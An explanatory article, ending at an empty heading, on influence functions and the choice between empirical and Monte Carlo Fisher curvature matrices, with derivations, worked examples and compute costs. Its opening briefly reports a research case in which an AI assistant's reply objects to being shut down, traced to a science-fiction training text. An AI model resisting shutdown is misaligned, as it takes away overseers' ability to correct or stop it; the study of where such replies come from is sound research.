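# Empirical Fisher and Monte Carlo Fisher as Curvature Estimates for Influence Functions

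## Influence functions and the matrix they invert

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. Frank Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Researchers have since used them to find mislabelled examples, explain individual predictions and trace language models' behaviour to particular documents. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential training text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. For a model with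 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing".

The direct way to learn what a training example contributed is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two models. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, requires one training run per example, which *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) calls infeasible for large language models. Influence functions replace the retraining with a formula that uses gradients of the trained model and the inverse of a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. Most of the difficulty is in computing that inverse.

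### From reweighting one example to a score

Take a network with D parameters, collected in a vector θ, and N training examples. Let L_n(θ) be the loss on example n and L(θ) the average of these losses. Suppose that training has found parameters θ_0 that minimise L. Now lower the weight of example n by a small amount ε:

θ(ε) = the minimiser of L(θ) − ε L_n(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original problem, and at ε = 1/N example n has vanished from the average. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so

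∇L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L_n(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this condition with respect to ε and set ε = 0. The average loss contributes H dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the D × D matrix of second derivatives of L. The reweighted example contributes −g_n, where g_n is the gradient of its loss at θ_0. (The product rule yields one more piece, but it carries a factor ε and drops out.) Hence dθ/dε = H^-1 g_n, and extending this straight line to ε = 1/N gives the estimated effect of deleting the example:

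change in parameters ≈ (1/N) H^-1 g_n

We usually want to know how deleting a training example changes a query, meaning a model output or test loss, rather than how it changes the parameters. If q is the gradient of the query, the chain rule gives a change of (1/N) q^T H^-1 g_n. The factor 1/N is the same for every example, so it is commonly dropped, and q^T H^-1 g_n is called the influence score. When the query is a test loss, a positive score means that deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example helped. Some derivations, including the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), have the opposite sign because they raise the weight of the example instead of lowering it.

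A one-parameter example shows how accurate the estimate can be. If we fit a single number θ to data x_1, ..., x_N with the loss (θ − x_n)²/2, the minimum θ_0 is the mean and H equals 1. The formula predicts that deleting x_n moves the mean by (θ_0 − x_n)/N, while the true shift is (θ_0 − x_n)/(N − 1). With 100 data points, the estimate is off by one per cent.

What does the inverse do? A symmetric matrix such as H divides parameter space into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors v_k, each with its own curvature, the eigenvalue h_k. In these terms the score is a sum over directions:

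q^T H^-1 g_n = Σ_k (q · v_k)(g_n · v_k) / h_k

Directions in which the loss is nearly flat count most because the formula divides by their small eigenvalues, while steep directions count little. An error in a small eigenvalue can therefore distort the score more than a similar error in a large one.

### Why the Hessian gives way in neural networks

For a network of 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries, and inverting a D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations. Iterative solvers such as conjugate gradients and LiSSA, which sums a truncated series using small batches of data, avoid storing the matrix because they need only its products with vectors. But each product takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often require thousands of products. A user can reduce the work by computing q^T H^-1 once per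 query, then taking its dot product with each training gradient.

The derivation also assumes a unique minimum, where every eigenvalue of H is positive. Large networks usually have many equally good parameter settings, so some eigenvalues are zero and H has no inverse. Unfinished training can leave other eigenvalues negative, which flips the sign of their terms in the sum above. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study of vision-language models, reports that the solver repeatedly hit negative curvature and stopped early, and that the resulting influence values depended strongly on how many iterations it could run.

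Developers also rarely train a network to a minimum, because they want to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of L at θ_0 is then not zero, so the derivation's starting condition fails. If we deleted an example and continued training, the result would mostly reflect the additional training rather than the deletion.

The usual first repair is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity, λI, to the matrix before inversion. This raises every eigenvalue by λ, so if none was negative, no direction can receive a weight above 1/λ. As λ grows large, the score shrinks towards (1/λ) q^T g_n, a scaled dot product of gradients with no curvature information. Damping also changes the quantity that the score estimates, since it has the same effect as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² for moving away from the trained parameters. Comparisons between solvers can therefore mislead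 if their damping differs. Koh and Liang had found LiSSA more accurate than conjugate gradients, but *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traced the difference to software that applied different damping strengths to the two solvers.

Damping makes H safe to invert only if λ exceeds the size of its most negative eigenvalue, and a λ that large may outweigh the curvature in the flat directions that matter most. Most recent work therefore replaces H as well as adding damping. Below, C is the curvature matrix a method inverts, including any damping, and the score is q^T C^-1 g_n.

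### The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix and the residual

The usual replacement comes from looking at the loss in two stages. A network first turns its parameters into outputs u_n for example n. In a classifier these are the logits, one raw score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The loss then compares the outputs with the label. Applying the chain rule twice splits the Hessian into two parts, H = G + R, with

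G = (1/N) Σ_n J_n^T M_n J_n

R = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k r_nk ∇²u_nk

Here J_n is the output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. M_n is the output-level Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The vector r_n, with entries r_nk, is the output-level gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, so the loss gradient with respect to the parameters is g_n = J_n^T r_n. For softmax with cross-entropy loss, r_n is the vector of predicted probabilities p_n minus the one-hot label (a vector with 1 at the observed class and 0 elsewhere), and M_n = diag(p_n) − p_n p_n^T.

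G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), the Hessian one would get if the outputs were linear in the parameters. Common losses are convex in the outputs, so neither M_n nor G has negative eigenvalues, and G + λI is invertible for any positive λ. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped GGN as standard practice for this reason.

The residual R contains the curvature of the network itself. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) describes when it can be ignored. R is negligible when the model fits every training example almost perfectly, because each r_n is then close to zero. It is also negligible in very wide networks, because their outputs stay nearly linear in the parameters throughout training. In networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, the blocks of R within a single layer are zero, although the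 blocks that link different layers need not be.

G can differ from H even at a minimum. The average of J_n^T r_n is zero there, but the individual r_n can remain large, as they must when the labels are noisy or when several next words are plausible. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) collects evidence that G accounts for most of the largest eigenvalues of H. This is weaker support for using G in influence functions than it seems, because the inverse gives the largest eigenvalues the least weight.

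### The proximal Bregman response function

So far G looks like a compromise, chosen because it is safe to invert. Bae and colleagues gave it a better justification by changing the quantity that the score should predict. They replaced the average training loss with an objective that has its minimum at θ_0 by construction, even if training stopped early:

(1/N) Σ_i D_i(u_i(θ), u_i(θ_0)) − ε L_n(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖²

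D_i is a Bregman divergence. It measures how far the loss at the new outputs exceeds a straight-line prediction made from the old outputs:

D_i(u, u') = loss_i(u) − loss_i(u') − r_i^T (u − u')

Here u' are the outputs at θ_0. For a convex loss, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) maps ε to the parameters that minimise the whole objective. It describes how the parameters change when example n is removed, while both the parameters and the predictions on the training set are kept close to their original values.

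Now repeat the derivation. At ε = 0 the gradient at θ_0 is zero, so the starting condition holds. The second derivative of the divergence again splits into a GGN part and a residual. The residual, however, carries as its weight the output-level gradient of the new objective, and subtracting the straight line has made that gradient zero at θ_0. The residual disappears exactly, with no assumption about width, activations or fit. The output-level Hessian stays as it was, because a straight line has no second derivative, and the penalty on distance adds λI. The result is

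dθ/dε = (G + λI)^-1 g_n.

The damped GGN is therefore exactly the right matrix for this question. *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise describes the formula as giving the exact influence on a different object rather than an approximate influence on the old one.

For softmax with cross-entropy, the observed label enters the loss only through a term linear in the logits, and the divergence cancels linear terms. Bae and colleagues describe the divergence as equivalent to training on soft targets, with the model's own predictions replacing the original labels. Observed labels still determine g_n but have no direct role in the matrix.

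To test whether the PBRF describes real networks, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples per network, one at a time. They compared the influence estimates with the results of retraining from the original initialisation, retraining from θ_0, and directly optimising the PBRF objective. The table gives the correlations for changes in test loss on networks trained on a tenth of the MNIST digit images.

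| Network | From initialisation (Pearson) | From θ_0 (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The agreement with the PBRF is strong, though the rank correlation for LeNet is only moderate. The same study divided the distance between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The three largest came from starting at θ_0, the damping penalty and unfinished training. The errors from linear extrapolation and the solver were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

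People may still want to know about retraining, but Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, do not need exact leave-one-out predictions. Grosse and colleagues accept the PBRF as their target but expect it to miss large reorganisations of a model during training. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) concludes by a different argument that the estimates are similarly local and hold for a limited time of fine-tuning on a slightly altered loss. The justification for the damped GGN is therefore exact but local, and experiments are needed to show how well it predicts retraining.

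### Testing scores against retraining

The standard experiment yields the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) average the measured query over several random seeds, since the same data can produce different models. The predicted change for a subset is the sum of the influence estimates of the examples left out. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual changes across subsets, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Multiplying all the influence estimates by a positive constant doesn't change the LDS, because only their order counts.

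Hong and colleagues used this measure to test how much dropping the residual worsens influence scores. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting, and computed scores with the full Hessian, the GGN and progressively rougher approximations ending in K-FAC, a layer-by-layer factorisation. In an eight-layer network, the step from Hessian to GGN accounted for 72% of the total fall in LDS after 10 epochs (passes through the data), 19% after 100 and 5% after 1,000. This fits the formula for R, which shrinks as the training errors shrink. The pattern is not perfectly regular, as the share was 40% for a four-layer network after 100 epochs. These networks are too small to settle the matter for language models, but the results show that the residual can carry useful information when a model is far from fitting its data.

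### Which outer products?

The GGN has no negative eigenvalues, but it is still as large as the Hessian. For softmax with cross-entropy, G equals the exact Fisher, which is the average outer product of log-likelihood gradients with labels distributed as the model predicts. Computing these outer products requires no second derivatives, and methods can compress or factorise their average without forming the full matrix.

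Papers differ on which labels to use when approximating the GGN with an average of gradient outer products. The Monte Carlo Fisher takes the gradients at labels sampled from the model, while the empirical Fisher takes them at the observed training labels. Grosse and colleagues insist on sampled labels and warn that the training labels give a matrix with less favourable properties. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses observed labels, on the grounds that the curvature should come from the training objective. The derivation starts from that objective, but it leads to the Hessian, and no step turns the Hessian into an outer product of observed-label gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) builds what it calls a Gauss-Newton matrix from the gradients of the training samples, so a matrix's name does not reliably show which labels were used.

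## What the two Fisher matrices measure

The exact Fisher and the empirical Fisher differ only in the labels used to compute them. The exact Fisher measures how quickly the model's predictions change as its parameters change, while the empirical Fisher measures how much the loss gradient varies across training examples.

### One form for both matrices

Suppose that the loss is a negative log-likelihood, so that L_n = −log p(y_n | x_n), where x_n is the input, y_n is the observed label and p is the model's predicted distribution. Write r_n(y) for the output-level gradient that example n would have if its label were y. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters would be J_n^T r_n(y), and its outer product with itself would be J_n^T r_n(y) r_n(y)^T J_n. The Jacobian J_n depends on the input but not on the label, so a change of label affects only the middle of this product.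 Both Fisher matrices, and the GGN too, therefore have the form

(1/N) Σ_n J_n^T M_n J_n

where M_n is a small square matrix with one row and one column per output. The table gives M_n in each case.

| Matrix | M_n |
|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher, F_emp | r_n(y_n) r_n(y_n)^T, where y_n is the observed label |
| Exact Fisher, F | The average of r_n(y) r_n(y)^T over all labels y, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities |
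| Monte Carlo Fisher, F_MC | r_n(ỹ_n) r_n(ỹ_n)^T, where ỹ_n is a label sampled from the model's prediction |
| GGN, G | The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs |

In the empirical Fisher, M_n is the outer product of a single vector, so each example contributes in at most one direction of parameter space and F_emp has at most N non-zero eigenvalues. In the exact Fisher for a classifier with C classes, each example can contribute in up to C − 1 directions. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, counts the lower rank of the empirical Fisher as a practical advantage, because parts of the matrix are easier to compute. For influence functions, the lower rank is also a drawback, because after damping, every direction in which the matrix is zero receives the largest possible weight, 1/λ. A Monte Carlo Fisher with one sampled label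 per input also has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, but sampling more labels per input raises that limit.

For softmax with cross-entropy, the exact Fisher's M_n takes three lines to work out. Drop the index n and let e_y be the one-hot vector for class y, so that r(y) = p − e_y. When y follows the model's prediction, the average of e_y is p. The average of e_y e_y^T is diag(p), because e_y e_y^T has a single 1, at position y on the diagonal. Hence

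E[(p − e_y)(p − e_y)^T] = pp^T − pp^T − pp^T + diag(p) = diag(p) − pp^T.

This is the output-level Hessian of the cross-entropy loss, so the exact Fisher and the GGN agree here.

Take a model that gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The diagonal of diag(p) − pp^T is then (0.21, 0.16, 0.09), whatever the label. The diagonal of the empirical version is (0.09, 0.04, 0.01) if the observed label is the first class and (0.49, 0.04, 0.81) if it is the third, so a surprising label gives the example much more weight. Averaging the empirical version over the three possible labels, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, gives diag(p) − pp^T. For the first entry, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.21.

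For squared error, the loss (u − y)²/2 is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian with mean u and variance 1, and its output-level gradient is the error r = u − y. In the empirical Fisher, M_n is r². In the exact Fisher, M_n is the average of r² when y is drawn from the model's Gaussian, which is 1. An example with an error of 3 therefore counts nine times as much in the empirical Fisher as in the exact one, and an example with an error of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much. Martens gives a case with one parameter θ and one data point with target 0. The loss is θ²/2, and its Hessian and exact Fisher are both 1 everywhere, while the empirical Fisher is θ². At θ = 0.1, the inverse of the empirical Fisher is 100, while the inverse Hessian is 1.

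### Why the exact Fisher equals the GGN

The agreement for softmax and squared error follows from a general identity. Differentiating −log p twice gives

−∇² log p = (∇ log p)(∇ log p)^T − (∇²p)/p.

If we average both sides over labels drawn from the model's own distribution, the last term becomes Σ_y p(y) ∇²p(y)/p(y) = ∇² Σ_y p(y), which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. The expected outer product of gradients therefore equals the expected Hessian, provided the labels come from the model. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls the outer-product form the type-I Fisher and the Hessian form the type-II Fisher. Type I needs only first derivatives, and type II shows the link to curvature directly.

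Applied to output derivatives, the identity shows that the exact Fisher's M_n is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, averaged over labels drawn from the model's predictive distribution. The GGN's M_n is the same Hessian at the observed label. The two are equal whenever this Hessian does not depend on the label.

This happens when the likelihood belongs to an exponential family and the network's outputs are its natural parameters, which means that

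log p(y | u) = u^T T(y) − A(u) + log h(y)

for some functions T, A and h. The label and the outputs meet only in the term u^T T(y), which is linear in u and so has no second derivative. The output-level Hessian is ∇²A(u) for every label. For softmax, T(y) is the one-hot vector and A(u) is log Σ_k exp(u_k), whose second derivatives are again diag(p) − pp^T. For squared error with one output, A(u) is u²/2, with second derivative 1.

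Martens proved this general form of the equality, and the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) includes it as a standard proposition. Earlier results covered squared error and cross-entropy separately. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) adds that statisticians knew of the connection before that from Fisher scoring, a method for fitting models.

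The condition can fail in practice. Martens considers a network that predicts both the mean μ and the log-variance γ of a Gaussian. These are not natural parameters, and the second derivatives of the loss contain the label y:

exp(−γ) × [1, y − μ; y − μ, (y − μ)²/2]

At μ = γ = 0 and y = 2 the matrix is [1, 2; 2, 2], where the semicolon separates the two rows. It has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss is not convex in the outputs and the GGN is no longer guaranteed to be positive semidefinite. The exact Fisher remains positive semidefinite. Averaging over the model's labels removes the off-diagonal entries and leaves [1, 0; 0, 1/2]. Martens recommends either using the Fisher in such cases or converting the outputs to natural parameters first, and shows that both give the same matrix.

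The equality also requires the loss to be the negative log-likelihood itself, not a multiple of it. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes H and G ten times larger but doesn't change the Fisher of the underlying distribution. The average outer product of the loss gradients becomes a hundred times larger, because it scales with the square of the multiplier.

### The argument that the empirical Fisher is also a GGN

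A GGN depends on where one cuts the loss into an inner function, which the approximation treats as linear, and a convex outer function, whose curvature it keeps. The usual cut falls between the network's outputs and the loss. Defenders of the empirical Fisher cut later. They take the predicted probability of the observed label, b_n = p(y_n | x_n), as the inner function and −log b_n as the outer one. The first derivative of −log b is −1/b and the second is 1/b², which is the square of the first. The GGN for this cut is therefore

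(1/N) Σ_n (∇b_n)(∇b_n)^T / b_n² = (1/N) Σ_n g_n g_n^T = F_emp.

The algebra is correct, and a programmer can easily obtain the empirical Fisher by accident. This happens when they count the softmax as the network's last layer and apply the GGN formula to the logarithm of its probabilities. Counting the softmax as part of the loss instead gives the exact Fisher. Martens reports that Schraudolph, who introduced the GGN in 2002, recommended this second choice. It linearises less of the computation.

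Kunstner and colleagues accept that the empirical Fisher fits the formal definition of a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix but deny that this makes it a good approximation to the Hessian. For squared error, the probability is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so splitting the loss at the probability separates it into a logarithm and an exponential that undo each other. The approximation then keeps the curvature of the logarithm and discards that of the exponential.

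The identity from the previous subsection shows exactly what goes missing. Taken at the observed labels and averaged over the training set, it reads

H = F_emp − (1/N) Σ_n (∇²b_n)/b_n.

The last term averages to zero under the model's own labels, but it need not be zero at the observed ones. The usual cut discards the residual R, whose weights r_n shrink as the model fits its data. Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between H and G that shrinks in the same way. With the late cut, the weight on the discarded part is −1/b_n. Because the probability b_n is at most 1, this weight has magnitude at least 1, however well the model fits. Kunstner and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition, under which a cut yields a GGN only if the derivative of the outer function can reach zero.

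In Martens's one-parameter example, the Hessian is 1 and the empirical Fisher is r², so the discarded part is 1 − r². As the fit improves, the empirical Fisher goes to zero and the discarded part approaches the entire Hessian. More generally, if a model fits every example so well that all the individual gradients vanish, the empirical Fisher also vanishes, but the Hessian can remain nonzero.

For cross-entropy, the exact Fisher's M_n, diag(p) − pp^T, also goes to zero as the predictions approach certainty, but the empirical Fisher's M_n does so much faster. In a two-class model with one logit that gives the observed label a probability of 1 − δ, the exact Fisher's M_n is δ(1 − δ) and the empirical Fisher's is δ². At δ = 0.01, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

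Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the two cuts for influence functions in diffusion models, which generate images by learning to predict the noise in corrupted ones. With the usual cut, the GGN equals the Hessian whenever the network's outputs are linear in its parameters. With the late cut, the exponential of the negative loss would have to be linear in the parameters. This condition doesn't hold even for linear regression, where the GGN with the usual cut is exact.

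In diffusion models, one sign of which matrix a method inverts is whether that matrix depends on the training targets (the true noise). These models train on squared error, so the targets do not appear in the ordinary GGN. Zheng and colleagues had found that an earlier attribution method scored best when they replaced the targets in its loss with zeros. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that this substitution changed the curvature matrix only because the matrix was an empirical Fisher.

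### How far predictions move

If we change the parameters by a small step d, the outputs on example n change by about J_n d. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, then has a simple approximation. Averaged over the training inputs, the divergence between the old and the new predictions is

KL ≈ ½ d^T F d

with an error of third order in d. The exact Fisher thus converts a step in parameter space into a change in predictions. Observed labels play no part in this, because a comparison of two sets of predictions does not involve them.

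For a classifier the formula has a direct reading. Let v = J_n d be the changes in the logits. Then

v^T (diag(p) − pp^T) v = Σ_k p_k v_k² − (Σ_k p_k v_k)²,

which is the variance of the logit changes when the class follows the model's prediction. The divergence is about half this variance. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, since the softmax probabilities stay the same. A moderate change to the logit of a class that the model considers almost impossible also adds very little.

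This reading fits the proximal Bregman response function. For softmax with cross-entropy, the Bregman divergence in its objective is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The damped exact Fisher therefore determines how strongly each change in the parameters is penalized. A direction that barely alters the model's predictions on the training inputs gets a small penalty, so training examples can more easily influence the parameters along it.

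Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, turned this property into a different kind of score. Ordinary influence functions often return the same few outliers for many queries, because such examples have large gradients and would shift the whole model. Barshan and colleagues instead looked for the training example that most changes the query's loss for a fixed change in the model's predictions. Reweighting example n by ε moves the parameters by about ε F^-1 g_n. By the formula above, the predictions then change by

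½ ε² (F^-1 g_n)^T F (F^-1 g_n) = ½ ε² g_n^T F^-1 g_n.

If this change is capped at a fixed amount, the largest permitted ε is proportional to 1/√(g_n^T F^-1 g_n), so the new score is the old one divided by √(g_n^T F^-1 g_n). On CIFAR-10, Barshan and colleagues collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary scores produced only 4,869 different images, and relative scores about 26,430. The derivation requires F^-1 F to cancel, which happens only if the score uses the same matrix that measures changes in predictions. An empirical Fisher in the denominator would still reduce the scores of examples with large gradients, but it would no longer hold the KL divergence fixed.

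### How much gradients vary

The empirical Fisher has an equally precise meaning. Write ḡ for the average training gradient, which is the gradient of L. The average outer product splits into two parts:

F_emp = (1/N) Σ_n (g_n − ḡ)(g_n − ḡ)^T + ḡ ḡ^T.

The empirical Fisher F_emp is the uncentred second moment of the individual gradients, which equals their covariance plus the outer product of their mean ḡ. At a minimum of the training loss, ḡ is zero, so F_emp equals the covariance. If training stopped early, the outer product adds weight in the direction in which the model was still improving.

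*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) classifies H and F as curvature matrices and F_emp as a noise matrix, which measures how much the gradient varies from example to example. The paper illustrates this by estimating a mean with the loss (θ − x_n)²/2. The Hessian and the exact Fisher are both 1, but the empirical Fisher at the minimum equals the variance of the data. If that variance is 4, the empirical Fisher is 4, and collecting more data will not bring it closer to 1.

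Optimisers based on the empirical Fisher often work well, and Kunstner and colleagues suggest that this may be because the matrix captures gradient noise. Dividing by it shortens the steps in directions where small batches give unreliable gradients. This possible explanation gives no reason to use the matrix in an influence score, where there is no noisy training step to correct.

### The empirical Fisher's place in the sandwich variance

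Classical statistics has a formula that contains both curvature and gradient noise, with a separate position for each. Suppose that someone collected N new examples from the same source and trained the model again. At the old parameters θ_0, the average gradient on the new data would differ from zero by chance, with a covariance of about F_emp/N. The new minimum would lie at a distance of about −H^-1 times that gradient. The trained parameters therefore vary from one dataset to another with covariance

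(1/N) H^-1 F_emp H^-1.

This is the sandwich variance, associated with Peter Huber and Halbert White. It gets its name because the empirical Fisher sits between two inverse Hessians. It remains valid for large samples when the model's assumptions about the noise are wrong. If the model is correct, F_emp and H agree in large samples, and the sandwich variance reduces to H^-1/N.

The formula is closely tied to influence functions. Deleting example n changes the parameters by about (1/N) H^-1 g_n. Taking the outer product of each of these changes with itself and adding them up gives

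Σ_n (1/N²) H^-1 g_n g_n^T H^-1 = (1/N) H^-1 F_emp H^-1.

The sandwich is thus the sum of the outer products of the estimated deletion effects. For a query with gradient q, the sampling variance is about the sum of the squares of (1/N) q^T H^-1 g_n over the training set. The empirical Fisher appears when we combine the influences of many examples, but we still invert the Hessian.

The mean-estimation example shows how much error a mix-up causes. With 100 data points and a variance of 4, the variance of the sample mean is 4/100 = 0.04, which is also what the sandwich gives. The inverse of the exact Fisher gives 0.01, which would be right if the data had the variance of 1 that the model assumes. The inverse of the empirical Fisher gives 0.0025, which is even further below the correct value. This estimate also shrinks as the data get noisier, when the variance of the mean actually grows.

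A related formula, Takeuchi's information criterion (1976), estimates how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. It puts this gap at Tr(H^-1 F_emp)/N, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the matrices ideally come from the true data distribution. If F_emp equalled H, the estimate would be D/N, where D is the number of parameters. Thomas and colleagues note that the number of parameters predicts the gap poorly in neural networks. In their experiments, Takeuchi's criterion did better than common measures that use curvature or sensitivity alone. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) likewise finds that it captures the gap well in networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters during training. These results suggest that the difference between the two matrices contains useful information, which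 a method loses if it substitutes one for the other.

### Two meanings of "empirical Fisher"

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the name "empirical Fisher" for different matrices, as Kunstner and colleagues explain. In work close to statistics, "empirical" means that the average runs over the observed inputs, because their true distribution is unknown, while the labels still follow the model. Machine-learning researchers usually take the use of observed inputs for granted, so they call this matrix the Fisher and reserve "empirical" for the version that also uses the observed labels.

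| Inputs | Labels | Name in statistics | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their true distribution | From the model | Fisher | Fisher |
| Training inputs | From the model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher |
| Training inputs | Observed | No common name | Empirical Fisher |

The statistical usage also appears in machine-learning papers. *Modify Training Directions in Function Space to Reduce Generalization Error* (2023) defines its "empirical Fisher" as an expectation under the model's own Gaussian output distribution, which this section calls the exact Fisher. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) follows the other convention and describes the empirical Fisher as the uncentred covariance of the gradients. Thomas and colleagues refuse to use the name for a matrix of observed-label gradients, and Kunstner and colleagues say the name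 may be "a fateful historical misnomer".

Sindlinger and colleagues use another name, "pseudo-Hessian", for the matrix in TrackStar, an attribution method for language models. It is built from the autocorrelation of compressed gradients from both training examples and queries. A reader also cannot tell from the names K-FAC and EK-FAC which Fisher matrix was used. K-FAC originally used labels sampled from the model, but Kunstner and colleagues report that others re-implemented it with observed labels. They also list the paper that introduced EK-FAC among those that substituted the empirical Fisher, whereas Grosse and colleagues later ran EK-FAC with sampled labels.

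The most important difference between F_emp and F_MC is where their labels come from. A Monte Carlo estimate of the exact Fisher F must sample labels from the model's predictive distribution, as F_MC does. F_emp uses the training labels, so it is not a Monte Carlo estimate of F, though it is easily mistaken for one because both matrices replace an expectation over labels with a single label per input. F_MC gets closer to F as more labels are drawn from the model, while more training data brings F_emp closer to the second moment of the gradients under the true label distribution. That second moment matches F only if the model describes the data well enough.

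## How to compute each estimate

Both estimates average outer products of gradients over the training inputs, with the parameters fixed at θ_0. Their code can differ only in the line that supplies the label. The choice of label affects whether a user can reuse gradients and which computational shortcuts are safe.

### The two procedures

The Monte Carlo (MC) Fisher takes six steps:

1. Run the input x_n forward through the network to get the outputs u_n and the predicted distribution.
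2. Draw a label ỹ_n from that distribution and treat it as a constant from then on.
3. Compute the loss at ỹ_n and run a backward pass, which gives g̃_n = J_n^T r_n(ỹ_n).
4. Add g̃_n g̃_n^T to a running total. For several draws per input, repeat steps 2 and 3 and add the average of the outer products.
5. After the last input, divide the total by N and add the damping λI. The result is C.
6. Run a separate backward pass on each observed label y_n to get g_n, and compute the score q^T C^-1 g_n.

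The procedure does not use the observed label until step 6. Grosse and colleagues call g̃_n a pseudo-gradient to distinguish it from the training gradient g_n. The pseudo-gradient cannot replace g_n in the score, because the score concerns the loss on the observed label.

The empirical Fisher takes five steps:

1. Run x_n forward through the network.
2. Compute the loss at the observed label y_n and run a backward pass, which gives g_n.
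3. Add g_n g_n^T to a running total and, if there is room, store g_n.
4. Divide the total by N and add λI to get C.
5. Compute the score from the stored g_n, or compute g_n again if there was no room to store it.

Sampled labels must stay fixed for as long as a program works with one version of the matrix. The code in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* builds the MC Fisher one column at a time and passes the same random seed to every column, so all columns use the same labels. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (2026) estimates curvature from forward passes alone, by slightly changing the parameters and measuring how the loss on sampled labels changes. It also keeps the labels fixed, because drawing new ones each time would change the loss far more than the small parameter changes do.

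### Passes, caching and storage

Drawing a label takes almost no time compared with a backward pass. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) timed elastic weight consolidation with several versions of the Fisher's diagonal. This method trains a network on a series of tasks and penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier ones. On a series of five two-class image tasks, training took 627 seconds without the method and 817 seconds with it, whether the Fisher used sampled or observed labels.

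For influence functions, the empirical Fisher can take less computation than the MC Fisher because scoring requires the g_n anyway. The usual rough estimate is that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass is one unit, computing and storing every g_n takes three units per example, and the empirical Fisher then requires no further passes. The MC Fisher requires a second backward pass but can share the forward pass, so the total is five units per example.

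This saving depends on storing the gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes two gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a million of them take two petabytes. Methods that store gradients therefore compress them first, for example by random projection. A user who doesn't store the gradients must go through the data once to build C and again to compute every g_n for scoring. Both estimates then take six units per example, so the empirical Fisher no longer provides a saving.

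The scoring pass often takes more compute than estimating the curvature matrix. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out that searching a whole training set for influential examples requires a backward pass over all of it. If the gradients aren't stored, each new set of queries requires another pass. The curvature matrix has to be computed only once per trained model, and a random subset of the training inputs may be enough.

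The two estimates have the same storage needs for the matrix itself, including in layer-by-layer factorisations such as K-FAC. If N is small, a user can instead collect the gradients as the columns of a D × N matrix A and apply the Woodbury identity:

(λI + AA^T/N)^-1 = (1/λ) [I − A (NλI + A^T A)^-1 A^T]

This requires inverting only an N × N matrix. For the empirical Fisher, the columns of A are the gradients g_n, which are also used for scoring. The MC Fisher requires a second set of columns, the pseudo-gradients, and each additional draw per input adds another N columns.

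### How noisy a sampled label is

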